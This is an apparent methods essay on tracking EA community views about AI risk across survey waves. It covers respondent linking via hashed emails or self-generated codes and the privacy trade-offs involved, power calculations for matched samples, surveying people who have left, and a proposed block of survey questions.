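Linking a respondent's answers across survey waves provides a record of what they said earlier, so researchers do not have to rely on the respondent's memory. The EA Survey's hashed email addresses can provide this link. The same address always produces the same string of characters, and the address usually cannot be recovered from the string. Organisers can therefore store the strings, delete the addresses, and look for strings that appear in both waves.

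The link breaks if a respondent gives a different address or, as Wildeford notes, gives none. Someone who graduates and replaces a university address with a work one gets a new string. In the data they look like one person who left and another who joined, so broken links can make turnover look higher than it is. An account login, which the 2024 survey offered, should still link a person's responses after they change address if they keep the account.

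Self-made codes avoid the use of addresses. At each wave, respondents answer a few questions whose answers shouldn't change, such as the first letter of their mother's name, their month of birth and how many older brothers they have. These answers form the code. *Self-generated identification codes for anonymous collection of longitudinal questionnaire data* (1984), a study of school students, linked 92% of cases over one month and 78% over one year.

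*CANDIDATE* (Sandnes, 2021) cites a less successful study of 745 people, in which codes linked 75% of records correctly, left 22% unmatched and linked about 3% to the wrong person. A wrong link can make someone appear to have changed their mind when they haven't. But if two randomly chosen people disagree about AI half the time, that error rate would add less than 2 percentage points to the share who appear to have switched.

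The unmatched records are a bigger worry. Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher (2010) warn that losing them may bias the results. They recommend building the code from more questions and accepting codes that differ by only a few characters. *Challenges in Assigning Panel Data With Cryptographic Self-generated Codes* (Beckord, 2024) describes a crime study whose researchers accepted such near matches across 13 waves, but they also compared respondents' handwriting, which an online survey can't do.

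Every method of linking a person's responses across surveys reduces anonymity to some extent. If the survey data contains hashed addresses, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and check for a match, which Sandnes calls a "phonebook attack". In a small community, many people have such a list. Organisers can add a secret piece of text to each address before hashing it, but this protects people only while the text stays secret.

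Sandnes's own tool shortens the codes so that several people in the wider world share each one, and he suggests about ten times as many possible codes as participants. This protects people less when an attacker already knows who might have taken part. With 2,000 participants and 20,000 codes, nearly four-fifths of the people in a community of 5,000 would have a code no other member shared. Sandnes accepts that no linking method is fully anonymous, because if organisers can find a person's answers to delete them, those answers can still be traced to that person. Organisers should therefore keep the linked records private and publish only totals.

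The EA Survey's organisers have already linked people's responses across years to investigate a similar question. The share of respondents who called themselves left-wing fell between 2022 and 2024, and one reader guessed that scandals had driven leftists out. The organisers could find about 730 of the roughly 3,200 people for whom they had a 2022 login or address in the 2024 data. Left-wing respondents were missing about as often as centrists (77% and 74%). But 61 of the 228 left-wing respondents they traced had moved to the centre-left, while only 7 of 292 centre-left respondents had moved the other way. Much of the decline seems to have come from people changing how they described themselves. The organisers could use the same links to make this comparison for views on AI risk.

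### How many people would have to come back?

A useful recontact sample can be fairly small. Let *d* be the share of people who switch in either direction and *s* the net shift. The number of matched people needed is then:

***n* = [(1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *s*²)) / *s*]²**

This is the standard approximation for McNemar's test, and Stata's *power pairedproportions* gives a version of it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real shift of that size four times out of five.

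Suppose 25% of people switch, with 17.5% moving towards AI and 7.5% moving away, for a net shift of 10 points. Then:

*n* = [(1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √(0.25 − 0.01)) / 0.1]² = 13.9² ≈ 194

A switching rate of 25% is realistic, since 23% of the matched effective altruists crossed the line between near-top and lower ratings of AI from 2015 to 2017. The sample size depends much more on the net shift than on the switching rate:

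| Share who switch | Matched people needed for a 10-point net shift | For a 5-point net shift |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 116 | 469 |
| 25% | 194 | 783 |
| 40% | 312 | 1,254 |

To detect a rise from 40% to 50% with separate samples, organisers would need about 388 people in each wave.

The organisers traced about 23% of respondents from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, they would need to start with about 850 people to get 194 matched respondents. The 2024 survey had about 2,100 respondents, so the next wave might yield 480 matches. That is more than enough to detect a 10-point shift, but too few to detect a 5-point shift if a quarter of people switch answers.

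A sample of 194 people would be enough to detect the shift but not to measure it precisely, because the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. Comparing veterans with newcomers would take several times as many.

### Did you answer last time?

Asking whether someone took the previous survey is an easy way to check who responds. If 40% of the longer-standing members who answer the next wave say they also answered in 2024, then the 2024 wave probably reached about 40% of the community. Its 2,100 respondents would then imply a community of roughly 2,100 / 0.4 = 5,250 people that year. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

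When applied to people, the method tends to overstate how much of the community a survey reached, because some members answer every survey and others never do. It is still a useful check on retention estimates based on cohort sizes.

The answers also let researchers compare people who joined in the same year. If 2016 joiners answering for the first time rate AI much higher than 2016 joiners who have answered before, a new recruitment channel may have reached a different part of the community. If the two groups give similar ratings, a change in who answers is a less likely explanation for the trend.

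### Are people on their way out different?

In their 2023 survey, Moss and colleagues asked 398 people how their engagement had changed over the past year. It had fallen for 39%, stayed the same for 31% and risen for 29%. An analyst could compare how these groups rate AI, using those whose engagement had fallen as a rough stand-in for people who leave.

Some survey answers suggest that the groups might differ. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with EA, 16% said that too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason. But many people complain about a movement's priorities and stay. Moss and colleagues also warn that people who had withdrawn sharply were much less likely to answer the survey. Only about 4% of respondents had stopped working on EA projects altogether.

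In the 2024 EA Survey, however, 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and fewer than 5% thought it unlikely. Answers were similar whether respondents rated AI risk high or low. If these intentions predicted departures well, people who left would hold much the same views on AI as those who stayed, and departures would hardly affect the trend.

However, people seem to be poor at predicting whether they will leave. Joey (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, followed up 38 people he had met during his first year in EA. Five years later, 21 of them were noticeably less committed, and most of those he talked to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Linked answers would let organisers check whether the people who expect to leave are the ones who disappear.

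### Reaching people who have left

Joey's follow-up shows that acquaintances can trace people whom a survey would miss. It can't supply the missing part of the equation, because he deliberately didn't count a change of cause as drift and didn't report anyone's views on causes. He also tended to lose touch with people who left, so the true rate of drift may have been higher.

Acquaintances are less useful for reporting what leavers think. A commenter on *Retention in EA Part I Survey Data* objected that it relied on group leaders' impressions instead of speaking to the leavers. A group leader will usually notice that someone has stopped coming, but may not know how that person rated AI risk.

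A more direct approach is to email people who answered an earlier wave, agreed to further contact and haven't taken part since. If organisers kept each person's earlier answers linked to an email address, they already know how that person rated AI and only need to ask whether the person still considers themselves part of the community. People could answer with one click, and their replies would distinguish those who have left from members who skipped a survey.

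Even a small survey of leavers would narrow the range considerably. In community C, the data on entry year alone were consistent with a change among stayers of anywhere from −19 to +24 points. A random sample of 100 leavers would give their original support for AI to within about 9 points. Because leavers were 30% of the community and stayers 70%, the resulting error in the estimate for stayers would be 9 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 4 points. The range would then be about −8 to 0 points.

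The leavers who reply will not be a random sample. In the 2023 survey, people who reached the survey through the email to earlier respondents were more satisfied with EA than those who reached it in other ways, and leavers who answer an email from the movement are probably also on better terms with it than those who don't. But by the same arithmetic, if the replies overstated leavers' support for AI by 10 points, the estimate of the stayers' original support would be only about 4 points too low.

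### Keeping one question the same

None of these comparisons works if the main question changes between surveys. In the 2019 EA Survey, for example, the same people answered two versions of a question on the same form. When they could rate each cause separately, global poverty received the most "top priority" ratings. When they had to choose one of five broad causes, the long-term future came first, with 41%. Of those who had rated climate change a top priority, 46% chose the long-term future. If the organisers had used one version in 2018 and the other in 2019, readers might have concluded that the community had changed its mind.

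At least one rating question should keep the same wording, answer options and place on the form in every wave. If organisers have to reword it, they can give half the respondents the old version for one wave and measure the difference. Neither step will stop the meaning from drifting, since "risks from AI" probably brought different things to mind in 2015 than it does now.

### A block of questions to add

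An organiser with space for seven short questions could use these, roughly in order of how much each one adds:

1. **How much of the community's resources should go to reducing risks from AI?** Without the same wording and options at every wave, there is no trend to explain.
2. **In what year did you first get involved?** This separates joiners from everyone else.
3. **May we link your answers to your past and future surveys?** For people who agree and return, this shows change in both directions.
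4. **How would you have answered question 1 at the time of the last survey?** This covers people without a link. For those with one, it also shows how far memory goes wrong.
5. **Did you answer the last survey?**
6. **Are you more or less engaged than a year ago?**
7. **How likely are you to be involved in three years?**

People who answered an earlier wave but haven't returned should get a separate form with three questions: whether they still belong to the community, how they would answer question 1 today, and how they would have answered it at the last survey. This form would take more work per reply than the main survey, but no question on the main survey can replace it.

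With complete matching and a known retention rate, organisers could work out by subtraction what the leavers thought at the first wave. They still couldn't work out what the leavers think now. Writing L2 for the leavers' average today, the change of mind among everyone who belonged at the first wave is:

**(1 − *l*) × (S2 − S1) + *l* × (L2 − L)**

In community C, support for AI among the 700 stayers fell from 300 people to 270. Of the 300 leavers, 100 had supported AI. If 160 of the leavers support it now, perhaps because they left EA to work in AI safety, support among the original 1,000 members has risen from 400 to 430. If only 40 do, it has fallen to 310, but the stayers would give the same answers in both cases.
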